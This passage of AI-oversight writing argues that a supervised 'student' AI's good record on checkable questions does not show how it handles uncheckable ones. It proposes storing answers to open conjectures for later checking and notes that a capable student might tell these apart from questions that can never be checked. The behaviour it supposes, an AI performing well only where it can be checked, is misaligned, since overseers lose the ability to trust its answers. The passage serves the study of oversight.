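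After success in 20 held-back subjects, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 21/22, or 95%, for success in the next one. But the rule assumes that the next subject is a random draw from the same pool, and an uncheckable subject differs from the other 20 in the very respect that matters. Ebtekar and colleagues prove more generally that even if we learned the complete answer to every past problem, every possible answer to the next one would still be consistent with what we had seen. Experience alone therefore cannot justify assuming that the next problem is like the others.

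If the student couldn't tell which questions somebody could check, it couldn't treat them differently, and success on checkable questions would be evidence about the rest. An overseer can get closer to this by asking questions that nobody can answer yet, such as whether an unproved conjecture is true, and storing the student's answers and reasoning. Some of these questions will be answered years later. If the student couldn't predict which ones, its record on them is a fair sample of how it handles questions that look uncheckable at the time. But a capable student can probably distinguish a conjecture that someone may eventually prove from a question such as whether two more months of life are worth constant nausea. The stored answers would not help break the tie on questions like the second.
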